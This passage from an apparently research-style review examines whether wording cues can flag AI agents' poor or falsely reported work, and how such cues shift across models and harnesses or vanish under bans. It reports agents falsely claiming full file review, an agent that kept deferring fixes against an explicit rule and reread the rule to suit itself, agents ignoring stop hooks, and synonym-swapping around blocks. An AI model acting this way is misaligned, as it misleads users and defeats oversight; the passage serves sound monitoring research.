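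| Test data | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Neural model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| Unseen model | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |

The detectors' scores fell by at most 0.04 on an unseen model, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 on unseen tasks. The decision trees scored lowest on Qwen3-Max-Thinking (0.847) and highest on Claude Opus 4.5 (0.957). Training on related models probably doesn't explain the small drop. For six of the eight models, the training data included another model from the same developer, which could have made the test too easy, but scores were still 0.901 and 0.951 on the two without one, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

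Shared tasks may explain more of the transfer. The detectors were trained on seven other models' attempts at the test tasks, so they could have learned which tasks usually end in a false success. Advani reports no test in which both the model and the tasks were new. The labels for all eight models also came from one list of completion phrases, so a detector that had only learned the list would transfer well. A detector trained on several models can probably work on another one in the same setting, but these results don't show that any particular phrase predicts false success across models.

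Tells based on an agent's actions don't necessarily transfer to a new model better than tells based on its words. On AppWorld, where the decision trees used only the agents' API calls, the AUROC fell from 0.972 on a random split to 0.856 on an unseen model. It fell only to 0.953 on unseen tasks.

#### Recognising a model by its wording

Models differ enough in word choice that a program can usually tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Logistic regression on single words and pairs of words reached 85.5%. ChatGPT's characteristic phrases included "certainly" and "such as", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on".

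Those models date from 2024, so the phrases are out of date, but the general finding still holds for newer models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports 80% accuracy in identifying which of eight models from different families wrote a text, using word and character patterns. Guessing would give 12.5%.

Two models can share a tell despite these differences. One might write "certainly" far more often than the other, while both write "pre-existing" when they give up. But the differences can mislead anyone who pools transcripts from several models. Suppose one model does poor work in 30% of its 1,000 sessions and writes "certainly" in 60% of them, and another does poor work in 10% of its 1,000 sessions and writes "certainly" in 10%. Suppose also that the word is unrelated to the quality of either model's work. In the pooled data, 27% of sessions with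 "certainly" contain poor work, compared with 16% of those without it, only because the model that does poor work more often also uses the word more often.

Advani's unseen-model test avoids this error because all the conversations in each test come from the same model. Anyone with a collection from several models can avoid it by calculating precision separately for each one. A word can also be a tell in two models but a much stronger one in one of them. In the study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, "guess" was a far stronger sign of poor work in DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

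#### Different models mislead in different ways

Two models can also fail equally often in ways that call for different searches. The next table shows how often each model in OverclaimBench misled the user about files it hadn't opened, either by omission or by explicitly claiming a full review. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40.

| Model | Harness | Omissions | Explicit overclaims | Explicit share of misleading reports |
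| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Codex | 46 | 28 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Codex | 31 | 44 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Codex | 22 | 34 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 12 | 22 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 15 | 42 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 14 | 48 | 77% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 8 | 31 | 79% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 5 | 35 | 88% |
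| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 5 | 42 | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 1 | 39 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0 | 36 | 100% |

A perfect detector of false claims would find all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports but only 8 of Grok's 62. A list built from Grok's omissions would fail on Opus 5, which never wrote a report that misled by omission.

The same word can also appear in both honest and misleading reports. In an example that Smyth and colleagues quote, Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs against the minutes of a meeting, without mentioning that it hadn't opened 219 of them. Opus 5 also wrote "cross-checked" in its report on those proofs, but only about the file headers. It disclosed that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". With only one example from each model, we can't tell how often either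 uses the word this way.

### A new harness around the same model

The paper doesn't discuss it, but the table also shows that all seven models that ran in Claude Code have a higher explicit share than any of the five that ran in other harnesses. Four of the seven are non-Claude models from three other developers. This suggests that the harness affects how an agent misleads, perhaps through its instructions for writing the final report. But no model ran in two harnesses, so differences between the models could also be the cause.

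The paper's second experiment is better evidence, because it kept the model and the program the same and changed one instruction. When Smyth and colleagues prohibited subagents, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 45 misleading reports, all of which contained a false claim of full review. When they required subagents, it wrote 48, of which 14 were misleading by omission. A search for false claims would therefore have found every misleading report when subagents were prohibited, but missed 29% of them when subagents were required.

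Users don't always know about such instructions. Smyth and colleagues cite a bug report that one version of Claude Code instructed only Opus 5 not to start subagents unless the user asked. In their main experiment, where the agent was free to choose whether to use subagents, Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Opus 5 in none.

#### Three changes to Claude Code

The quality complaints of spring 2026 show how quickly a harness can change around a fixed model. Anthropic gives these dates for the three changes behind them:

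| Change | In effect | Models affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Someone who used Opus 4.6 with the default settings, and sometimes returned to an idle session, could have worked under five combinations of these conditions in about seven weeks. The Claude Code logs with the counts of "simplest" end on 1 April, so they overlap with the first two changes.

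The instruction to write less probably would have affected a phrase list most directly. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final report. An agent that writes less has fewer chances to use any phrase on the list, so the list might flag fewer sessions even if the agent gave up just as often. The agent might also leave out an honest caveat to save space. Lower effort could instead make poor work more common without changing the wording, which would raise the precision of even a phrase unrelated to quality.

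These are predictions, because Anthropic published no phrase counts. It did find that the instruction hurt the work itself. When it removed individual lines of the prompt, it found that the instruction had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

#### The provider and the conversation so far

Even the company that runs an open model can make a difference. Smyth and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50 times through each of two providers. It missed 61% of planted defects through one and 42% through the other. Among incomplete reviews, explicit false claims were about equally common (64% and 61%). The quality of the work seems to have differed much more than the wording, although part of the gap could be chance.

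Some harnesses switch models during a session, and the new model may imitate the style of the old one. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model take over a chat after another had written the first four replies. A classifier correctly labelled DeepSeek's replies as not Claude Sonnet's in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. Most of the evidence pointed to imitation of style. For example, the effect was much smaller when another model had first paraphrased Sonnet's replies. It was still present six turns after the switch.

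A phrase that appears after a switch between models may therefore come from the earlier model's habits. If so, it might have little to do with the quality of the later model's work, but Tian studied ordinary chats and didn't measure quality.

A long conversation can change a model's habits even when the model and version stay the same. When Tian asked Gemma 3 27B for a random digit, it usually answered 3 in new conversations (94%) and 7 in long ones (77%). A phrase tested only in short conversations may be more or less common in long ones.

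### A new version in the same family

A model family keeps some of its style from one version to the next but loses a lot of it. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions in each of five families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and tested them on the three later ones. Sun and colleagues' method identified the family 99.6% of the time for the versions it had trained on and 72.0% of the time for later ones. When the versions stayed the same but the topics and instructions changed, accuracy fell only to 95.0%.

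Small updates may affect tells less than large ones. Modarres and colleagues used words and characters to distinguish Llama 3.1 70B from two later models. They succeeded only 60% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B and 69% of the time with Llama 4 Maverick, where guessing would give 50%. They used about 800 prompts, and a classifier with more text would probably do better on both pairs.

For *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave recent models the essay prompts that other researchers had given earlier models in 2024. In the essays on health misinformation, the largest difference in common words was between the older and newer groups of models. The one exception was Mistral Nemo, which the researchers had placed in the newer group, but it came out in 2024, so it fits the pattern too.

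Essays that open with a safety disclaimer became more common in Claude's Haiku models, reaching 46% in Haiku 4.5, but almost disappeared from GPT models (0.2% in GPT-5.4 Mini). Contractions such as "can't" were twelve times as common in Haiku 4.5 as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a search for "cannot" but not "can't" could miss many more admissions of failure after an update.

An ordinary search for contractions such as "can't" missed some of them because models used eight different characters as apostrophes, so the researchers had to allow for all eight.

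Both a version change and a product change affected how often models used the word "goblin". OpenAI saw mentions rise further with GPT-5.4, then fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking after it retired the "Nerdy" personality in mid-March. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, although that model never had the personality. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

A model's habits seem fairly stable when there is no new release. In *Forty Questions* (2026), fourteen models' favourite one-word answers matched their earlier favourites on 89% of questions after gaps of weeks to three months. That is no worse than the 84% match between two halves of a single day's answers, though each half had fewer samples.

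#### The missing test

These studies measure how models write, not whether the wording predicts poor work. No published study seems to have tested a phrase as a warning sign in one release and again in the next.

Advani comes closest to testing whether a tell survives a change of model. Detectors trained on 2024 conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73 on the 2026 models. Advani attributes the low score to changes in how agents express false success. But the tasks also changed, from tau-bench to tau2-bench, and the detectors were trained on conversations from two models instead of seven. The result shows that an old detector can become much less useful, but not how much of the loss comes from new versions.

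Monitors that read a model's internal states have kept working after the model changed. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that almost never cheated on the paper's coding tasks. The monitor could still detect cheating in a later version that had learned to cheat often through reinforcement learning.

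### How a frequent phrase can lose its precision

Counting how often a phrase appears after an update isn't enough to show that it still predicts poor work. In an invented example, an agent reviews files in 1,000 runs and leaves some files unread in 500 of them. It writes "I read every file" in 60% of the incomplete runs and 20% of the complete ones. An update then makes the agent more thorough, so that only 200 runs in 1,000 are incomplete. The table shows two possible results.

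| | Before the update | After, if the agent only reads more | After, if its wording changes too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete runs | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Incomplete runs with the phrase | 300 | 120 | 60 |
| Complete runs with the phrase | 100 | 160 | 340 |
| All runs with the phrase | 400 | 280 | 400 |
| Precision | 75% | 43% | 15% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

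In the last column, the phrase appears in 400 runs, as it did before the update, so someone who tracked only its frequency would see no change. But its precision has fallen from 75% to 15%. The base rate is 20%, so a run with the phrase is now slightly less likely to be incomplete than an average run.

Precision alone can also be misleading. It falls to 43% in the middle column only because incomplete runs are rarer there. A run with the phrase is still about twice as likely to be incomplete as the average run.

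A large drop in incomplete runs is realistic, since requiring subagents in OverclaimBench cut incomplete reviews by 43%.

### Testing a phrase again after each change

A phrase list needs a new test whenever the model, the harness, the instructions or the provider changes. A sensible routine would look like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks that resemble the agent's real work and that it sometimes fails. Keep them private so that developers can't train on them.
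2. Run each task several times in fresh sessions with the public version of the harness. Record the model, harness version, settings, provider and date.
3. Label every new run using the final state or the tool records, without looking at the agent's wording.
4. Count the phrase in good and bad runs, allowing for different spellings and apostrophes.
5. Recalculate the base rate, precision and recall, and compare them with the previous results.
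6. Drop the phrase if its precision is no longer clearly above the base rate.
7. Read some of the bad runs that the list missed, and test any new candidates on other runs.

The accuracy of the new precision estimate depends on how many runs contain the phrase. If 40 of 100 such runs are bad, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If 8 of 20 are bad, it is about 21 points, which is too wide to detect most changes. When a phrase appears in 12% of runs, it takes more than 800 runs to collect 100 examples. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

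The tasks also need to cover the agent's real working conditions, because a test can easily miss a problem. Anthropic's staff and evaluations didn't reproduce the complaints at first, and the instruction to write less passed several weeks of testing. Tasks that ran without breaks would never have triggered the fault that deleted reasoning. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use the public version.

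A classifier may need retraining as well as retesting. Advani tried retraining for a change of domain, adding labelled examples from the new domain to the training data. With 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, the AUROC of the logistic regression rose from 0.69 to 0.83. That of the decision trees fell from 0.66 to 0.54, so logistic regression, the simpler detector, seems the better choice for frequent updates. Advani didn't test whether retraining works for a new model. It would also take a lot of labelling. False successes made up about 6% of Advani's conversations, so finding 100 would mean checking about 1,600.

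## What happens when a tell is banned, blocked or trained away

The easiest way for a user to deal with a phrase that predicts poor work is to hide it. jola.dev's *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing* gives a script that replaces disliked phrases on the user's screen, so "load-bearing" becomes "cooked" and "honest take" becomes "spicy doodad". Claude still writes the original phrases, and its work doesn't change.

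This is clearly not better work, but a user who bans a phrase in the agent's instructions or blocks it with a hook could get much the same result without noticing. So could a developer who penalises the phrase in training.

### Goodhart's law and four outcomes

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The word "pre-existing" might be a useful sign that an agent is giving up on a failed test, as long as nothing discourages the agent from writing it. If a hook blocks every message that contains the word, the agent can get past the hook by fixing the test, but rewording the message takes much less work.

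Suppose an agent often stops at a failed test and calls the failure "pre-existing", and the user bans the word. At least four things can happen.

| Outcome | What the agent does after the ban | Effect on the work | Effect on what the user knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better work | Investigates the failure and fixes it | Improves | Nothing is lost |
| Synonym | Stops and writes that the test "was already failing" | None | Little changes, but a search for the phrase finds nothing |
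| Silence | Stops and doesn't mention the test | None | The user loses a warning |
| Lost disclosure | Does its own task well, but no longer mentions a failure that really did come first | None | The user loses a true and useful fact |

The phrase disappears in all four cases, so counting it can't show which one happened. In relocation, the tell disappears because it was banned, blocked or trained away, but the poor work continues with a synonym or with no telltale phrase at all. Lost disclosure instead affects sessions in which the agent was working well. A single ban can cause all four outcomes in different sessions.

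### The "carry-forward" case

In a 2026 essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer describes trying for a month to stop an agent from putting off work. The developer was preparing a release of an open-source bug-finding tool, with one Claude agent planning the work and another carrying it out. The release had no deadline, and the developer had told the planning agent that every outstanding fix belonged in it. The agent still kept proposing to move some fixes to a later version that nobody had planned.

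The agent often called this "carry-forward". When the developer asked what the term meant, the agent admitted to "inventing a phantom future release" and called the term "sleight-of-hand". Naming the problem didn't solve it:

1. Within a day, the agent had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review.
2. The developer wrote "no carry-forward, we fix everything in the list", and the agent conceded that it had done the same thing again.
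3. The next morning, the agent proposed shipping the release with seven known bugs documented for later. It cited the no-deferral rule in support, calling the alternative a "silent-deferral pattern".

The developer had banned deferring any work, but the agent argued as if the rule only banned deferring work without reporting it. The agent satisfied that weaker rule by writing down the seven bugs, and it fixed none of them.

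Forgetting the instruction doesn't explain this behaviour, because the agent had accurately quoted the rule in an earlier message while listing some items as "acceptable to defer". The second agent, which had a separate memory, also offered deferral as an option while noting that the rule excluded it.

The developer objected to the practice as well as to the term, so the case is not simply an example of a failed word ban. The essay's only outright phrase ban was on closing offers such as "want me to X". When the developer had the agent examine its own messages, the agent predicted that "your call" or "the next step is X" would replace the banned offer. The developer dropped the ban within a day, so the essay doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

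This is an anecdote from one developer and one project. An agent searched about six weeks of chat history for the incidents and found more than a dozen, but nobody counted how often work was deferred before and after each new rule. The case shows that an agent can renounce a word and continue the behaviour, but it can't show how often that happens.

The developer's next rule described how a response should end instead of listing words to avoid. The agent should stop at "done", without proposing next actions, announcing future work or waiting for permission to continue. The old endings hadn't returned after hundreds of turns of varied work. But the developer had already seen the same pressure appear elsewhere in another project, and suspected some of the improvement came from avoiding the problem rather than fixing it. The rule could also lead the agent to disclose less, because it may treat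 mentioning a gap as announcing future work.

#### New excuses

Some users in the Hacker News discussion of Vanik's report described excuses they hadn't seen before. The user who stopped the agent at "simplest fix" now also saw "I've been burning too many tokens" and "this has taken too many turns". Another reported that Claude kept suggesting it was late and time to stop. After that user told Claude about a deadline, Claude used it as a reason to put work aside.

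None of these users connected a new excuse to a phrase they had blocked, so their reports aren't evidence that blocking one phrase leads the model to use another. A new model version or a change to Claude Code could have introduced the new excuses. Several other users had noticed no decline, and one warned that people look for patterns "to the point of being superstitious".

Meiklejohn wrote 52 rules in 14 days, each in response to something the agent had just done. Some of them may have worked even though new incidents kept happening, because a rule that stops one kind of incident doesn't prevent other kinds.

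### Blocking words while a model writes

Researchers have tested word bans more systematically on reasoning text, usually to make it shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) presents NoWait, a program that makes it almost impossible for a model to use certain words. Its list of 17 words includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "now" and "any". The program blocks every token that contains a listed word, except accidental matches that its developers exclude, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

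*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) applied a similar penalty to eight words and phrases. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, stayed nearly the same at every level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. This suggests that hesitation words were neither a major cause of the model's errors nor essential for correcting them, although blocking them could have prevented some errors and left others uncorrected.

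*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) warns that NoWait can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy because it blocks all reflection words. The paper's method lets the model write these words and uses each one as a cue to check whether the model has reasoned enough.

When a word is blocked, the model's use of a synonym can also be helpful. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes blocking "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, since such uses often led to pointless confirmation of earlier work. The block sometimes caught a useful "wait" too, but the model could begin the same correction with another word. An agent can likewise reword an excuse for stopping if its usual phrase is blocked.

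*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests the effect of adding a word instead of removing it. The paper compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" wherever that word was among the five most likely next tokens lowered its accuracy to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong. The trained model's useful corrections evidently depended on much more than writing "Wait".

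### Training against markers

A block has to run every time the model writes, while training changes the model itself. In training, developers can penalise particular words, or reward better reasoning and see whether that changes the words.

#### Penalising the words

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalised the words directly. They trained small reasoning models on mathematics problems with this reward:

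reward = C × (1 − a₁ × reflection penalty − a₂ × length penalty)

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each penalty runs from 0 to 1. One rises as the response uses more reflection words than the model's correct answers to that problem usually do, and the other rises as it uses more tokens than they do. The weights a₁ and a₂ always add up to 0.2, so a right answer gets a reward of at least 0.8 however many times it contains "wait". A wrong answer gets 0 even if it contains no reflection. The model therefore can't raise its reward by dropping a correction it needs to get the answer right.

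Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.8 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose responses became 53.1% shorter, and by 2.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose responses became 35.0% shorter. Without the reflection penalty, the smaller model gained only 1.4 points, although its responses shrank even more. This suggests that the penalty on reflection words did more to improve accuracy than just shorten responses.

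The effect on the reflection itself is less clear, because Yu and colleagues tracked reflection by counting the same keywords that the training penalised. The count would also have fallen if the models had learned to introduce some of their second thoughts with other words.

#### Rewarding the reasoning that helps

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published a method that leaves words out of the reward. It relies on the fact that a model often commits to an answer in the middle of its reasoning, for example by writing "the answer is 279", and then continues. The training works as follows:

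1. A program finds each answer that the model commits to and compares it with the correct one.
2. It divides the reasoning into segments at those points.
3. Segments that end in the right answer earn credit, with less for each repeated confirmation.
4. Segments that end in a wrong answer lose credit, even if the model had found the right answer earlier.

The model therefore gains credit for a "wait" that leads to a correction and loses credit for one that leads away from the right answer. Lee and colleagues counted hesitation phrases only after training. Compared with a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, their model hedged 14% less and used 41% fewer phrases that announce a change of approach, while its responses were nearly the same length.

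| Benchmark | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OlympiadBench | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| MinervaMath | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.3% | 47.5% |
| Average | 58.1% | 59.5% |

The wording changed much more than the accuracy. Each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference is about one problem. The paper interprets the model's more frequent use of phrases such as "can't be right" as productive self-checking, but they also became a third more frequent on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell.

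Still, the training didn't target hedging, so the model had nothing to gain from using synonyms for hedges. That makes the drop in hedging better evidence of a real change than it would otherwise be. The method's main limitation is that it needs answers a program can check, such as "279", and many coding tasks don't have one.

#### When a word vanishes by itself

A word can also disappear in training when nobody is trying to remove it. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) taught a small mathematics model to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the word never appeared in about three million tokens.

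Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same period, and "Next," became almost five times as common. These figures alone don't show that losing "wait" improved the model, or that "Next," took over its function. In a related experiment, a model that Kou and colleagues had taught to write "Next," instead of "wait" reached similar accuracy, so the improvement didn't depend on dropping "wait" during training. Accuracy also rose in OLMo-3, where a different training recipe more than doubled the use of "wait".

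#### Paying for the word "done"

Rewarding a model for a closing word can make its work worse. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that creates an image, repairs it over several rounds and ends by declaring DONE. In the version that worked best, the model lost 0.5 points for declaring DONE on a wrong image and earned no bonus for declaring it on a correct one, so stopping was worthwhile only if the model was certain the image was right.

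The researchers also tried adding a bonus for a correct DONE and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct. This lowered the confidence at which stopping became worthwhile to 50%. The model then declared DONE on 112 wrong images, which accounted for all but four of its final failures, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79.

This training at least compared DONE with the image. Pressure on a model's reasoning text often has no such check, and penalising that text can hide misconduct without stopping it.

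### People avoid notorious words too

Companies do something similar when they know that software will read their reports. Some investors use programs that count the words on a published list of negative financial terms. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao and colleagues) found that companies whose reports had more machine readers used fewer of these words after the list came out. They didn't cut back in the same way on negative words from an older, general-purpose list. A report can therefore score as more positive without the company doing any better.

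Researchers seem to have reacted similarly to the publicity about "delve". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that the word became less common in paper abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, continued to spread. The decline of "delve" is therefore poor evidence that researchers had stopped using ChatGPT.

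A phrase list should last longer if it only records matches for a person to review. An agent that never sees the list, and never has a message blocked because of it, has no reason to change its wording.

### Demanding evidence instead of different words

A hook can also require evidence for the agent's claims. Vanik's stop hook blocked any message with a listed phrase. Another stop hook for Claude Code, vnmoorthy's *groundtruth*, blocks claims such as "Done", "the bug is fixed" and "all tests pass" only if the same turn contains no recognised evidence. A passing test, a successful build or a search that finds the new code in a file would count.

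In the project's demonstration, a user asks Claude to create a file and end with the word "Done". Claude doesn't have permission to write the file, so it asks for permission and adds "Done." The hook blocks the message because no tool call has produced evidence. Claude then reports that all its attempts to write the file were blocked and that it has verified nothing. The hook has improved the report, so the user now knows what happened, but the file still doesn't exist.

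This is much better than a phrase ban, because a synonym for "done" that the hook recognises still needs evidence. Several kinds of poor work can nevertheless pass:

- **Unfamiliar wording.** The hook recognises claims by their form, so it misses a claim that fits none of its patterns.
- **Empty tests.** A test that checks nothing still counts if it finishes without an error.
- **Unrelated tests.** A passing test counts as evidence by its type, which doesn't guarantee that it covers the feature in question.
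- **No claim.** An agent that leaves something out, or stops without claiming to have finished, gives the hook nothing to check. Omissions were a common form of misleading report in OverclaimBench.

The hook's error rate is also unclear. The developer tuned it on 1,272 turns from one user's sessions, and successive versions reduced flagged turns from 30 to at most one. Most of the early flags were false alarms about academic writing. The hook now rarely interrupts that user, but the developer doesn't report how many unsupported claims it misses.

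#### Evidence that is only more words

84EM's *How I Stopped My AI From Confidently Making Things Up* describes a hook that has a small Claude model read each final message. The hook blocks specific facts, such as version numbers and prices, if the message gives no sign that the agent checked them. On its first day, it caught an agent that had misreported a project's identifier for a piece of outside software, and the agent then gave the correct identifier from the file.

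But this hook can't open files. It accepts phrases such as "I read" and "the file shows" as signs of a source, so an agent can satisfy it by adding a few words. Agents in OverclaimBench often claimed to have read files they had never opened, and this hook would accept many of those claims. It also flags true facts when the agent doesn't mention where they came from. 84EM acknowledges that the hook can check only whether a claim looks sourced.

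Anthropic recommends that users of Claude Code ask for evidence, such as test output or a screenshot, instead of an assurance that the work succeeded. Users can check this evidence without repeating the work. Anthropic also suggests having a fresh copy of the model review the result, but warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

A hook can't force an agent to do good work. In *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, LatencyKills reports that Claude ignored a hook's instruction to run tests, said it would obey in future, and ignored the instruction again a few turns later. That is one user's account, but Claude Code is also designed to let the agent stop after eight blocks in a row.

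### A test for relocation

A researcher has to measure the phrase and the behaviour separately, before and after a ban, to find out whether the ban improved the work. In an invented example, a team runs an agent 1,000 times without a ban on "pre-existing" and 1,000 times with one. When the agent stops before finishing a task, the team tells it to continue and gives it no other help. If the agent then finishes the task, the team labels the earlier stop as giving up.

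| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with the phrase | 200 | 20 | −90% |
| Sessions in which the agent gave up | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Gave up and used the phrase | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Gave up without the phrase | 80 | 168 | +110% |

Counting only the phrase would make the ban look much more successful than it was. If the agent had stopped giving up in all the sessions where the phrase disappeared, the number of sessions in which it gave up would have fallen by 108, to 92. It fell by only 20, and the number in which it gave up without the phrase more than doubled, as expected if the ban caused relocation.

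The phrase's precision is 60% both before and after the ban, so checking only the flagged sessions wouldn't reveal the problem. But its recall fell from 60% to about 7%, so it now misses most of the sessions in which the agent gave up.

A gap like this is plausible, because the warning that Prasad and colleagues tested also changed agents' wording much more than their behaviour. But that warning made the agents' reports more candid, so pressure doesn't always make reports less honest.

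Even the 10% improvement in the example could be due to chance. The agent gave up in 20% of sessions before the ban and 18% after it, and the margin of error on that two-point difference is about 3.4 points. Detecting such a small improvement reliably would take about 6,000 sessions before the ban and 6,000 after it. Detecting the relocation would take far fewer, since 100 sessions before and 100 after would usually be enough to show that giving up hadn't also fallen by 90%.

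#### Finding out where the behaviour went

The next step is to read the final reports from the 168 sessions in which the agent gave up without using the phrase, to see whether most of them blame the failure on something else in new words or don't mention it at all. A longer phrase list might catch the new wording, but it can't catch failures that the reports leave out, so those would need a different response.

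Lost disclosure needs to be measured separately, because it can happen even when the agent otherwise does everything right. The team could add a harmless failing test to 100 projects before the agent starts, and count how often the agent mentions it, in any words, in its final report. If the agent mentions it in 90 reports without the ban and only 50 with it, 40 fewer users learn about the failing test because of the ban. That could easily outweigh a small drop in how often the agent gives up.

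#### Keeping the comparison fair

The team should run both versions on the same tasks during the same period, in random order. A ban that began on 26 March 2026 would have coincided with the Claude Code fault that Willison highlighted, and the team might have blamed the ban for the agent's forgetfulness. If a hook enforces the ban, the extra turn it triggers may also improve the work. To separate the two effects, the team can send a plain "continue" to a random group of sessions without the ban.

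The label for giving up should not depend on the model's final report, because a change in wording could then look like a change in behaviour. Labels from model judges also need checking. Kou and colleagues had experts and two model judges look for genuine revisions in 60 sentences from before and after one model's reinforcement learning. The experts found that the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge found that it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, although that judge agreed with the experts fairly well on individual sentences. A team that uses a model judge should therefore have people check a sample of its labels from both before and after the ban.
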